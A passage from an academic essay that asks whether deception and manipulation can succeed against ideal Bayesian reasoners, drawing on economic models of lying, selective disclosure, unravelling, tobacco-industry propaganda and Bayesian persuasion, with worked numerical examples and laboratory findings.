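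On this definition, a lie need not deceive anyone. If everyone who writes a letter of recommendation exaggerates and every reader discounts accordingly, readers can still end up with accurate beliefs. People can also deceive without lying. A poker player who bets heavily on a bad hand hasn't lied, because a bet has no accepted meaning. Suppose the pot holds $100, he bets another $100, and his opponent knows that one such bet in three is a bluff. If she calls, she wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 two-thirds of the time, so she expects to gain nothing. Folding is therefore rational, but if she folds when he is bluffing, he wins the pot with the worse hand.

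A liar can succeed even against someone who knows exactly how he behaves, as in a game by Kristóf Madarász that Sobel discusses. The car buyer didn't know which kind of seller she was facing, and a defender of the vulnerability claim might blame her error on that. In a version of Madarász's game with illustrative numbers, a supplier knows whether a batch of goods is sound, with a value of 1, or worthless, with a value of 0. Both are equally likely. He gains 1 by calling the batch sound, but loses 2 if the buyer tests it and finds that he lied. The buyer wants to set a price as close as possible to the true value, and her loss is the square of the gap. The cost of a test is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.32, and only she knows it.

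In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing strategy alone, the supplier always tells the truth about a sound batch and lies about one worthless batch in four. When he calls a batch sound, it is sound with probability 0.8. If she doesn't test it, her best price is 0.8 and her expected loss is 0.16, so she tests whenever a test costs less than 0.16, which is half the time. Each lie gains him 1, but he loses 2 if she tests. Lying therefore gets him nothing on average, the same as honesty, so he has no reason to lie more or less often.

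The buyer knows his aims, his method and how often he lies. Still, for one in eight worthless batches, she believes him, skips the test and sets a price of 0.8. She could protect herself by ignoring what he says, but her average loss, including the cost of tests, would then roughly double. More generally, Sobel points out that a rational receiver is not deceived "on average", though she knows that the sender will sometimes deceive her.

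Some economists would deny that this is deception. Sobel reports that Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani call a belief false only if it conflicts with the receiver's prior information and the strategies that people are actually using. On that definition, nobody can deceive a receiver who knows those strategies and updates correctly. The disagreement resembles the one about whether a mistake is a false belief or an unjustified one. But the stricter definition oddly implies that a supplier who gets a high price for worthless goods by calling them sound has not deceived the buyer, because she already knew that a fifth of such claims were false. Most people who buy from strangers know that some such claims are false, and we don't usually think this makes it impossible to deceive them.

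American consumer law also conflicts with the stricter definition, because the victim of a deceptive practice may have done nothing wrong. According to Sobel, the Federal Trade Commission's guidelines count a practice as deceptive only if it misleads a consumer who acts reasonably and it makes a material difference to her. Under the same guidelines, an omission can be deceptive.

Not all deception is manipulation, as the case of the grumpy man who denies knowing the way to the market shows. If it were, any successful deception of an ideal agent would refute the vulnerability claim. The claim's defender could therefore say that deceiving an ideal agent is never manipulation. Iago's handkerchief makes this hard to maintain. An Othello with no tendency to jealousy would still wonder how another man came to have his wife's handkerchief, and he might rightly become a little more suspicious. Iago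 would have worked on his mind with the same care and for the same purpose as in the play. If Iago manipulates the jealous Othello, it seems arbitrary to call what he does something else when Othello reasons well.

### One success out of five

A sender who can't risk being caught lying can still choose which truths to tell. Sobel cites Rogers and colleagues, who call the use of true statements to deceive "paltering". The sender's advantage here is that the receiver doesn't see what he left out.

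Suppose each trial of a firm's new drug succeeds with probability 0.7 if the drug is effective and 0.3 if it isn't. A doctor thinks the drug is equally likely to be effective or ineffective. The firm runs five trials and sends her a leaflet with room for only one result. The firm truthfully reports a success. Unlike the prosecutor, the firm could look at all its results before choosing which one to show.

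What the doctor should conclude depends on how she thinks the firm chose the trial:

- If the firm chose one of the five at random, her credence that the drug works should be 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3), or 0.70.

- If the firm reports a success whenever it has one, the leaflet tells her only that the five trials did not all fail. The probability of this is 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 0.998, for an effective drug, and 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.832, for an ineffective one. Her credence should be 0.998 / (0.998 + 0.832), or about 0.545.

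- If she gives even odds to these two methods, she averages the probabilities. A leaflet reporting a success then has a probability of about 0.849 if the drug works and 0.566 if it doesn't, so her credence should be about 0.60.

A doctor who commits selection neglect updates on evidence as if nobody had selected it. She reaches 0.70 even if she has good reason to suspect that the firm picked its best result. This is plainly a flaw in her reasoning, and a firm that relies on it is exploiting a weakness.

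The doctor who gives even odds to the two methods has no such flaw, but a firm that picks can still mislead her. Suppose the side effects are bad enough that the drug is worth prescribing only if her credence in its effectiveness is above 0.58. Her credence rises to 0.60, so she prescribes it. Had she known that the firm picks, her credence would have been only 0.545, and she would have prescribed something else.

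Yet she is calibrated, meaning that 60 per cent of the claims to which she gives a credence of 0.60 are true. Suppose 1,000 firms pick which trial to report, another 1,000 report a trial at random, and half the drugs in each group are effective. The firms that pick send out about 915 leaflets reporting a success, 499 of them for effective drugs. The others send out 500, 350 of them for effective drugs. So 849 of the 1,415 drugs in these leaflets are effective, or 60 per cent. The doctor is too optimistic about drugs from firms that pick and too pessimistic about the rest, because she can't tell from a single leaflet which kind of firm sent it.

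She has already counted the success as a reason for suspicion. A firm that picks is more likely to have a success to report, so her credence that this one picks rises from 0.5 to about 0.65. Thinking further about the leaflet would tell her nothing more. A defender of the vulnerability claim can rightly reply that the firm exploited her ignorance of its method, but such ignorance is not a flaw in her reasoning.

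Selection does not always make evidence worse. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) examines whether the best results from a larger sample are more or less informative to a decision maker than the same number of random results. In the drug example, they are less informative. If the doctor calls the drug effective after a success and ineffective after a failure, she will be right 70 per cent of the time with random trials, but only about 58 per cent of the time with selected ones.

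Selection can also make evidence more informative. Suppose each of a student's test scores equals her ability plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. If she sits the test five times and reports her best score, it will be about 11.6 points above her ability on average, but its noise will have a standard deviation of only about 6.7 points. An admissions officer who knows what she did can subtract 11.6 and get a better estimate than a single random score would give. Di Tillio and his co-authors find that selection helps the decision maker in settings like this, with normal noise. So selection as such doesn't mislead an ideal agent, but it can when she doesn't know how much of it has taken place.

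### Why hiding bad news can fail

The firm benefited from having room for only one result. If the leaflet could hold all five, and the doctor knew that the firm had run five trials, reporting a single success would count against the drug. She would infer from the missing results that the other four trials had failed, and her credence in the drug would fall to about 0.07. A firm with two successes would therefore report both, and a firm with three would report all three. The doctor would then learn how all five trials had turned out, even though nobody had forced the firm to disclose any results.

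Economists call this unravelling. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, credits Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) with starting the study of people who can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Little's example of the argument uses a quality that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose a seller knows the quality of his goods and can either prove it or stay silent, and a buyer pays a price equal to the quality she expects.

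If only sellers with above-average goods (above 0.5) reveal their quality, a silent seller's goods must lie between 0 and 0.5, so the buyer pays 0.25. But a seller whose quality is 0.4 would do better to prove it and get 0.4. Once everyone above 0.25 reveals, the buyer pays silent sellers only 0.125, so those between 0.125 and 0.25 gain by revealing their quality too. In general, if sellers below any threshold *t* stay silent, the buyer pays them *t*/2, and a seller just below *t* gains by revealing. The process stops only when the buyer pays silent sellers nothing and every seller whose goods are better than the worst possible has proved their quality.

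This is the best support that the economics of disclosure offers for the idea that good reasoning protects against manipulation. A naive buyer who took silence to mean average quality would pay 0.5 for a silent seller's goods. Every seller whose goods were worth less than 0.5 would then keep quiet, and she would pay them twice what their goods were worth on average. The ideal buyer can't be exploited like this because she treats silence with the right suspicion. She doesn't have to know anything else about the seller, as long as he certainly has the evidence and could show it at no cost.

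### When silence might be innocent

In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye showed that unravelling can stop if the seller might have no evidence to show. Suppose quality is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each seller has an even chance of being able to prove his quality, whatever it is. A seller without evidence can't prove that he has none.

Let *t* be the quality below which sellers with evidence hide it. A silent seller may have no evidence, which has a probability of 1/2, and then his average quality is 1/2. Or he may have evidence of a quality below *t*, which has a probability of *t*/2, and then his average quality is *t*/2. The average quality of all silent sellers, and so the price the buyer pays them, is

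(1/2 × 1/2 + *t*/2 × *t*/2) / (1/2 + *t*/2) = (1 + *t*²) / (2 + 2*t*).

A seller of quality *t* must be indifferent between revealing and hiding, so this price must equal *t*. That gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

A seller who can prove that his quality is 0.6 therefore reveals it and gets 0.6. A seller who could prove that it is 0.1 says nothing and gets 0.414. Among 1,000 sellers, about 293 reveal their quality, 207 hide it and 500 have no evidence to reveal. The goods of those who hide are worth about 0.207 on average, half of what the buyer pays. She doesn't lose on average, because she pays the 500 sellers with no evidence 0.414 for goods worth an average of 0.5. The sellers who hide their quality therefore gain at the expense of those with no evidence.

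This effect occurs even when few sellers lack evidence. If 90 per cent have evidence, those below 0.24 can still hide by staying silent. If 99 per cent have it, the worst 9 per cent of them can still hide among the few who don't.

This is a harder case for the vulnerability claim than the drug leaflet. The buyer knows what sellers want, which of them stay silent, and how many of the silent ones are hiding something. She lacks only the information a particular seller is withholding from her. A defender can still call this ignorance, but the seller maintains it and profits from it.

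Before the seller had the chance to speak, the buyer expected a quality of 0.5. His silence lowers her expectation to 0.414, which is closer to the true 0.1, so he hasn't deceived her if we measure deception against her prior. Sobel rejects this measure, partly because it would make some messages deceptive even when they had no influence on the receiver's beliefs. Sobel instead compares her beliefs with what they would have been had the seller shown his evidence, and by this definition his silence is deceptive. This seems the better comparison for judging his conduct, because it depends on what he could have done. But it makes deception a very broad category, which includes a doctor's choice to spare a dying patient the painful details. A definition of manipulation would have to take more account of why someone kept quiet.

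### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in laboratory experiments whether people voluntarily disclose private information, as the unravelling argument predicts. In their game, a sender could disclose information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they did not get repeated feedback.

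The market for goods of uncertain quality shows how this failing differs from the predicament of Dye's buyer. Suppose every seller has evidence of quality, but a buyer treats silence as a sign that the quality is 0.3. Sellers with goods below 0.3 will stay silent, and their goods will be worth 0.15 on average. She overpays because her credences don't match the facts, and the sellers exploit her lack of suspicion by staying silent. Dye's buyer pays even more when a seller is silent, 0.414, but the goods of silent sellers in her market are worth exactly that on average.

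Bad sellers gain by keeping quiet in both markets, so their gain alone doesn't show whether receivers are reasoning badly. Showing that requires comparing what receivers infer from silence with what silent senders were hiding. Jin and colleagues find that many people infer too little, which supports the view that much successful concealment depends on a flaw in the receiver's reasoning. Their results also suggest that repeated feedback could reduce the problem. But in Dye's market, feedback would only bring a buyer's estimate to 0.414, and she still couldn't tell which of the silent sellers had something to hide.

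### The tobacco strategy

The tobacco industry provides a historical example of selected evidence. In 1953, the heads of six American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm to counter growing evidence that smoking caused cancer. In 1954, their new research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner modelled this strategy in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) to test whether it could work even if the industry shared only real results and its audience updated by Bayes' rule.

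In the model, a community of scientists chooses between two actions. Everyone knows that action A succeeds half the time. Action B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each round, those who favour B try it a number of times, share the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs. Policy makers run no tests. They begin with a credence below 0.5 that B is better and hear from some or all of the scientists. A propagandist sees the whole community's results and passes only those that favour A to the policy makers.

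Weatherall and colleagues varied the number of scientists from 4 to 50, how many times each scientist tried B per round, and how much better B was. They looked at runs in which the scientists correctly agreed that B was better. Without the propagandist, policy makers lagged slightly behind the scientists but reached accurate beliefs. With the propagandist, in many of the conditions, they became nearly certain that A was better. Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists.

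Suppose B succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the alternative hypothesis is that it succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of successes over failures matters. Ten scientists each try B ten times a round. On average, a scientist has six successes and four failures, a surplus of two successes. But an average of about 1.7 of the ten have more failures than successes by chance, and the propagandist passes on all of their results, which together contain an average surplus of 4.7 failures.

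A policy maker who listens to one scientist therefore receives, on average, 2.7 more failures than successes each round and moves steadily towards the wrong answer. If she listens to two, she still receives 0.7 more failures than successes. If she listens to three, she receives 1.3 more successes than failures, and over many rounds she will find the truth.

Weatherall and colleagues describe these policy makers as updating rationally on all the evidence available to them, which is true only in a narrow sense. The policy makers apply Bayes' rule to each result as if nobody had selected it, which is selection neglect. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that the policy makers may also count the same result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. The model is good evidence that real results can mislead people who don't allow for selection, but much weaker evidence that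 they can mislead an ideal agent.

An ideal agent who knew the propagandist's rule would find him useful. On average, he will have about 1.7 unfavourable results to share each round if B is better and about 6.3 if it is worse. When he sends her two, she can infer that the other eight scientists did not get unfavourable results, so she learns far more about the community from him than she could from listening to one scientist.

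If she didn't know his rule, he might mislead her at first, but he would find it hard to continue. Every result he sends contains more failures than successes. Even if B were worse and nobody were selecting, the probability of ten such results in a row would be only about 1 per cent. Unless she had almost ruled out selection at the start, she would soon suspect it and reinterpret everything he had sent. The firm with the leaflet has an easier task because it needs to mislead the doctor only once.

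Weatherall and colleagues also find that journalists who try to report both sides of a scientific question fairly can affect public belief in much the same way as the industry propagandist. A reader may see the same biased sample of studies from either source and draw the same false conclusion. Her reasoning is the same in both cases, so if only the propagandist manipulated her, the difference must lie in why the propagandist chose those studies.

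## Can the design of an inquiry steer a rational judge?

The tobacco propagandist picked from results he had already seen. The prosecutor in the opening example has less freedom, because he must choose his investigation before he knows its results. Kamenica and Gentzkow use a model of his case to explain how he can still steer a judge who understands his strategy.

### The model

The sender and the receiver share a prior about some fact, here whether the defendant is guilty. The sender chooses an inquiry, which in the model is a list of probabilities: how likely each result is if the defendant is guilty, and how likely it is if he is innocent. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, sets out the order of moves:

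1. The prosecutor chooses an inquiry.
2. The judge sees which inquiry he chose.
3. Chance settles whether the defendant is guilty, with the probability given by the prior.
4. Chance produces a result, with the probabilities given by the inquiry.
5. The judge sees the result.
6. She updates by Bayes' rule and convicts or acquits.

When the prosecutor chooses the inquiry, he knows no more about the defendant's guilt than the judge does, so his choice is not itself evidence. He cannot pay her or change how much she values a just verdict. He also commits to the inquiry, so he cannot change or hide it once its result is known.

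Commitment is a strong assumption, but it has real counterparts. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process if he fails to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and he will want to disclose the unfavourable evidence anyway. Major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. A school commits itself when it publishes a grading policy, because employers then know what each grade means.

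### Three investigations

Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, so that 300 of every 1,000 defendants are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 300 guilty defendants if an investigation fully reveals who is guilty.

The prosecutor's best investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It therefore reports "guilty" for 600 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 300 are guilty and 300 innocent. After such a report, the judge's credence in guilt is 0.5. She is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts.

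| Investigation | Convictions | Guilty acquitted | Innocent convicted | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 | 0 | 70% |
| The prosecutor's best | 600 | 0 | 300 | 70% |
| Fully revealing | 300 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent, yet she convicts 60 per cent of all defendants. Her verdicts are correct as often as they would have been with no investigation. For every 1,000 defendants, the prosecutor has replaced 300 wrongful acquittals with 300 wrongful convictions, and the judge regards the two errors as equally bad.

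The result hardly depends on the judge breaking a tie in his favour. He could choose an investigation that accuses 299 innocent people instead of 300. Her credence after "guilty" would then be slightly above 0.5, so she would strictly prefer to convict, and he would lose only one conviction in 600. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) drops the tie-breaking assumption and gives a general condition under which the sender still gets his full payoff. When there are finitely many states and actions, it is enough that every action the receiver might choose is her only best choice at some credence. The judge meets this condition, since her only best choice is to convict at 0.6 and to acquit at 0.2.

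### Why knowing his aim does not help

A listener who knows a liar's motive can better judge how much to discount what he says. The judge has no reason to discount the report, because she knows how often the investigation accuses innocent people, and half the people it accuses are guilty. If she trusted the report any less, her credence would be wrong.

What constrains the prosecutor is the rule that her expected posterior must equal her prior. His investigation obeys it: she ends up at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4, and the average is 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayesian rationality imposes no other restriction. For any collection of posteriors that averages to the prior, there is an inquiry that produces it. To find the inquiry, one calculates

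P(result | state) = (posterior in the state after the result) × P(result) / (prior of the state).

For an innocent defendant and the result "guilty", this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, which is 3/7. For a guilty defendant it gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3, which is 1.

The prosecutor can therefore choose how the judge's credence varies across cases, as long as its average equals her prior. She convicts when her credence reaches 0.5, so he gets the most convictions if it is exactly 0.5 in the cases she convicts and 0 in the cases she acquits. The fibre test described earlier left her credence above these levels, at 0.69 or 0.03, and she convicted 26 per cent of defendants. With the same prior of 0.2, the best investigation for the prosecutor would have led her to convict 40 per cent.

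These two features hold much more widely. Whenever an optimal inquiry leads the receiver to the action the sender likes least, she is certain that it is the right one. If the investigation ever cleared a guilty person, the prosecutor could change it to accuse him instead. That would add a conviction and make accusations more reliable, so the prosecutor could also accuse another innocent person and the judge would still convict. When the receiver does what the sender wants, slightly weaker evidence would typically have led her to do something else. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car salesman might benefit from telling certain customers that a car isn't for them, because this makes the remaining customers more willing to buy.

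### Reading the best inquiry off a graph

A graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's credence in guilt lets us find the sender's best inquiry without searching through all the possible ones. The payoff is 0 until her credence reaches 0.5, then jumps to 1.

An inquiry with two possible results picks out two points on this graph, one for each posterior. The prosecutor's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining them. His highest possible expected payoff is therefore the height, at the prior, of the graph's concave envelope, the line a string would follow if stretched tightly over the top of the graph. Here the envelope rises in a straight line from 0, at a credence of 0, to 1, at a credence of 0.5, and is flat from there. At the prior of 0.3, the envelope's height is 0.6 and the graph's is 0, so designing the investigation raises his expected payoff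 by 0.6.

Kamenica writes that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed this method in the 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency employed them to study negotiations. They worried that American negotiating strategy might reveal something to the Russians about the American arsenal.

If the judge applies a stricter standard of proof, convicting only at a credence of 0.9 or more, the string on the graph reaches 1 at 0.9, and its height above 0.3 is one third. The prosecutor now gets about 333 convictions, of which 33 are wrongful, which is much better for innocent defendants. But a judge whose values lead her to this standard thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. For her, the 33 wrongful convictions are as bad as the 300 wrongful acquittals she would have made with no investigation, so she has again gained nothing.

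### When the sender gains nothing

The sender gains nothing from an inquiry if, at the receiver's prior belief, the sender's payoff curve already meets its concave envelope. For example, if the prior probability of guilt is 0.5 or more, the judge would convict without an investigation, so holding one could only lower the prosecutor's chance of a conviction.

The receiver's response can also be gradual. A civil judge, for example, might award a claimant $100,000 multiplied by her credence that his claim is true. If her credence is 0.3 before the inquiry, she would award $30,000 without one. Because the award is proportional to her credence, his average award will still be $30,000 however he designs the inquiry. If the award rose more and more slowly as her credence increased, any informative inquiry would reduce his average award. If it rose faster and faster, he would do best to reveal everything.

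So the prosecutor's power comes from the verdict being all or nothing. Many other decisions are too, such as a vote, a purchase or the approval of a drug. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the receiver has finitely many options, and there is anything the sender would want her to know, he can gain from persuasion for almost every prior belief she might hold.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also describe a lobbyist who can fund a study for a politician. The politician will set a policy at her best estimate of what is good for society, while the lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of what is good for society and some fixed extreme. He does best to fund a study that reveals everything if society's good has more than half the weight, and to fund nothing if it has less. He does not want a slanted study in either case. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that where industries do fund slanted studies,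 the intended audience may not be fully rational, although the lobbyist might also be unable to commit, or have different aims from the one in the example. This lends some support to the idea behind the vulnerability claim, since slanted studies would then be a kind of influence that works on people but perhaps not on ideal agents.

### When sender and receiver start from different priors

The gradual response protects the civil judge only if she and the claimant share a prior. Alonso and Câmara show this with a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The bureaucrat's effort equals his expectation of the project's value, which may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Each knows the other's probabilities. Although the bureaucrat already expects a value of 1.7 and the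 politician expects only 1.1, the politician can expect a well-chosen inquiry to increase the bureaucrat's effort.

Instead, the politician's best experiment reveals only whether the value is 1.5. If it is, the bureaucrat's effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, the value must be 1 or 2, and his effort rises to about 1.83 because he thinks 2 is much more likely. The bureaucrat gives these two results probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, so he expects his effort to average 1.7, as it must. The politician gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and so expects an average of 1.8.

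Alonso and Câmara prove that the sender expects to gain from some experiment for almost every pair of priors, provided the receiver's action depends only on his expectation of a quantity with at least three possible values.

The politician gains only if her prior is closer to the facts than the bureaucrat's. If hers is exactly right, then of 1,000 such projects, the bureaucrat puts an effort of 1.83 into each of 900 that are worth about 1.06 on average. He updates perfectly at every step, but the politician has designed the experiment to avoid correcting his optimism. If his prior is right, his average effort is 1.7 and she gains nothing. The example is therefore better evidence that a sender can exploit a receiver's mistaken prior than that she can exploit his reasoning. The prosecutor's case avoids this complication, because he and the judge have the same beliefs and differ only in what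 they want.

### If the sender can cheat

Suppose there is some chance that the prosecutor can tamper with the result without the judge's knowledge. If he can, he will always change it to "guilty" or leave it so. The judge knows the probability that he can tamper.

If the chance is 20 per cent, he can compensate by choosing a stricter investigation, which accuses only two innocent people in seven when he doesn't tamper with it. Tampering raises the overall rate to three in seven, so her credence after a "guilty" report is still 0.5 and she still convicts 60 per cent of defendants. If the chance is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent, he can't compensate. Even if the underlying investigation never accused an innocent person, a "guilty" report would leave her credence below 0.5, so she would acquit everyone. A moderate loss of commitment therefore leaves his payoff unchanged, but a larger loss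 reduces it to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues find more generally that the sender's payoff is robust to imperfect commitment when their condition holds.

A prosecutor who can hide results but not falsify them does as well as one who must report everything, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran. The judge treats silence as bad news, just as buyers distrust a seller who could prove the quality of his goods but doesn't. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this version of the game has the same outcomes as the original, and that no other form of communication can give the sender more than he gets with full commitment. The prosecutor therefore cannot raise the conviction rate above 60 per cent.

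Secret additional tests are a greater threat to the sender. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, then privately runs more and shows only the outcomes he likes. Only he knows how many more he can run. They prove that he can't obtain his full commitment payoff if the receiver is sufficiently uncertain about that number and the sender could benefit from selective disclosure after running the experiment that would be best under full commitment.

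The original prosecutor doesn't meet the second condition. After "guilty" he already has his conviction, and after "innocent" the judge is certain, so no further test could change her mind. That would change if the judge could also convict on a more serious charge at a credence of 0.9. After a report of "guilty" had raised her credence to 0.5, he would be tempted to run more tests in secret and show her only those that supported the serious charge. If she suspected this and couldn't rule it out, then when he showed her nothing more, she would infer that some tests had gone badly. Her credence would fall below 0.5, and he would lose even the lesser conviction.

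*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) identifies settings in which a sender who discloses strategically can still produce the same posteriors as one with full commitment, because the receiver allows for his selection. The experiment he uses may be very different. For instance, a prosecutor who is known to run a test twice and report "guilty" if either run returns "guilty" could use a test that returns "guilty" for about 24 per cent of innocent people on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one returns "guilty" for an innocent person is then 3/7, as before. This kind of result requires the receiver to respond to silence with the action the sender likes least.

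A sender may also know something before he designs the inquiry, as a drug company does if it has already tested a drug on animals. The receiver can then treat his choice of experiment as evidence. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, finds that when experiments are costly, the sender's private information can help or hurt the receiver. If good news is not much more expensive to produce than bad news, confident senders run more informative experiments to distinguish themselves, and the receiver learns more than she would from a sender with no private information. If good news is much more expensive, senders who know different things may all run the same experiment, and she may learn less.

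### Persuasion in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested whether people use and respond to commitment as these models predict. In their experiment, an urn holds two blue balls and one red one, and the computer draws one. The receiver wins $2 for guessing its colour correctly. The sender wins $2 if the receiver guesses red, whatever the ball's colour. The sender can say "red", "blue" or nothing.

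The sender first chooses a rule for how often to send each message for each colour, and the receiver sees this rule. The sender then learns the colour and can secretly revise the rule. The message comes from the original rule with a fixed probability, which measures the sender's commitment, and otherwise from the revised rule. Fréchette and colleagues set this probability at 20, 80 or 100 per cent. Senders could lie in half of the treatments, and in the other half they could only tell the truth or stay silent.

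With full commitment and freedom to lie, this is the prosecutor's problem with a prior of one third. The sender should say "red" every time the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. If the sender can't lie, commitment should have the opposite effect and lead the sender to reveal less. Unravelling would bring out the truth without commitment, but a committed sender can promise to stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, which makes silence persuasive.

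The table gives preliminary results from Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2017), covering six treatments and 384 participants, each of whom played 25 paid rounds. It shows the correlation between the ball's colour and the receiver's guess over the last 15 rounds. A correlation of 0 means the guesses were unrelated to the colour, and 1 means they were always right.

| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
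|---|---|---|---|
| Senders can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Senders can lie: observed | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Senders cannot lie: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Senders cannot lie: observed | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Commitment moved the results in the predicted direction under both rules, but by much less than predicted. The published article draws the same broad conclusion. Receivers also paid more attention to the sender's original rule when that rule was more likely to produce the message.

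Many senders were not very good at persuasion. With full commitment and freedom to lie, they said "red" for 74 per cent of red balls and 44 per cent of blue ones. Across all senders, the ball was red about 46 per cent of the time when the message was "red", which is just too low to persuade a Bayesian. When senders couldn't lie, they revealed about half of the red balls, although they should have revealed none. In a 2019 version of the study, Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", in which some senders behave as if they had no power to commit. Neither aversion to lying nor errors in the receivers' updating can explain the pattern.

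The receivers also made mistakes. They were less likely to guess red after the message "blue" than after another message that implied the same probability of a red ball. In another treatment, Fréchette and colleagues changed the payoffs so that a rational receiver would guess red only at a credence of at least 0.75. Senders responded by giving more information, as the theory predicts. If the receivers had been perfect Bayesians, the correlation would have risen from 0.34 to 0.45, but the actual correlation stayed at about 0.2.

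These results don't count against the theorem about ideal receivers, which is a matter of arithmetic, but they do suggest that a typical human sender would do much worse than the prosecutor, even with full commitment. Senders may do better at simpler tasks. Fréchette and colleagues cite an experiment by Nguyen in which senders chose from a short list of ready-made strategies, and a large fraction chose the best one, given how receivers behaved.

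### What protects the judge

An opponent of the prosecutor who can also investigate protects the judge best. Suppose a defence lawyer can add tests to the prosecutor's investigation, which accuses 600 people, exactly half of them guilty. If the defence runs a test that conclusively identifies one guilty person and gives no information about the rest, 299 of the remaining 599 are guilty. The judge's credence in the guilt of each is then slightly below 0.5, so she acquits them all, and the number of convictions falls from 600 to one. The prosecutor could respond with a test that clears one innocent person. That would bring the judge's credence for the remaining 598 back up to 0.5, and she would convict them.

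As long as the judge is unsure about any defendant, one side or the other gains by adding a test. Both sides therefore stop adding tests only when she knows whether each defendant is guilty. She then convicts the 300 guilty defendants and acquits the rest.

Gentzkow and Kamenica found in 2017 that, depending on what the senders want, competition of this kind can reduce what the receiver learns unless each sender can add any available information to what the others provide. A defence lawyer who can't afford tests doesn't meet this condition. Adding more senders also doesn't help the judge if they all want the same thing, because a second prosecutor would have no reason to add to the first one's investigation.

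She is also safer if she can check for herself. Suppose she can discover the truth in any case by giving up the equivalent of a tenth of a just verdict. If a report left her credence at 0.5, she would check. To stop her from checking, the prosecutor has to raise her credence after "guilty" to 0.9. He then gets only about 333 convictions, and about 97 per cent of her verdicts are just. The possibility that she might check is enough to make him do this, so she never needs to. Kamenica reports a general result of this kind by Matyskova, who also found that the ability to gather information can sometimes leave the receiver worse off.

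The prosecutor's ignorance can also protect the judge. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) describes a prosecutor who doesn't know the prior probability of guilt, only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. If earlier prosecutors got as many convictions as they could, half of the people convicted were guilty and the prior is 20 per cent. If they tried to get as many acquittals as they could, the prior might be as high as 70 per cent. A cautious prosecutor designs his investigation for the lowest possible prior, 20 per cent, and accuses every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones, which guarantees him convictions in at least 40 per cent of cases. If the prior is in fact 30 per cent, he gets convictions in 47.5 per cent of cases instead of the 60 per cent he could have had if he had known it, and 82.5 per cent of the judge's verdicts are correct.

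### Errors that protect

If manipulation worked only through flaws, one would expect a flawed receiver to do worse against a clever sender than a perfect one. Senkov and Kerman (2024), in *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, describe a case where the opposite happens. A company wants to build a factory only if it will be profitable, and it hires a consultant who cares only about whether the factory is sustainable. The consultant investigates and recommends that the company continue or stop. The true probabilities are:

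| | Loss-making | Profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Sustainable | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Without advice, the company would stop the project and be right 60 per cent of the time. If the company is rational, the consultant's best plan is to recommend continuing whenever the project is sustainable, and half the time when it is unsustainable but profitable. When the consultant recommends continuing, the probability that the project is profitable is then exactly 0.5. The company follows the advice and is still right 60 per cent of the time.

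Now suppose the company neglects the correlation between profit and sustainability. It knows that 40 per cent of projects are profitable and 65 per cent are sustainable, but it multiplies these figures and concludes that 26 per cent are both, when the true figure is 30 per cent. It therefore finds the consultant's recommendation less convincing than it should. To persuade it, she has to recommend continuing with 93 per cent of the profitable but unsustainable projects instead of half of them. The company is now right 64.3 per cent of the time.

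Senkov and Kerman prove that neglecting the correlation helps the company if and only if it makes the company underestimate how often its interests and the consultant's coincide. They coincide when a project is both sustainable and profitable, or neither. The true probability of this is 0.55, but the company thinks it is 0.47. With other numbers, the same error could leave the company worse off. The benefit also depends on the consultant knowing about the error and adapting to it.

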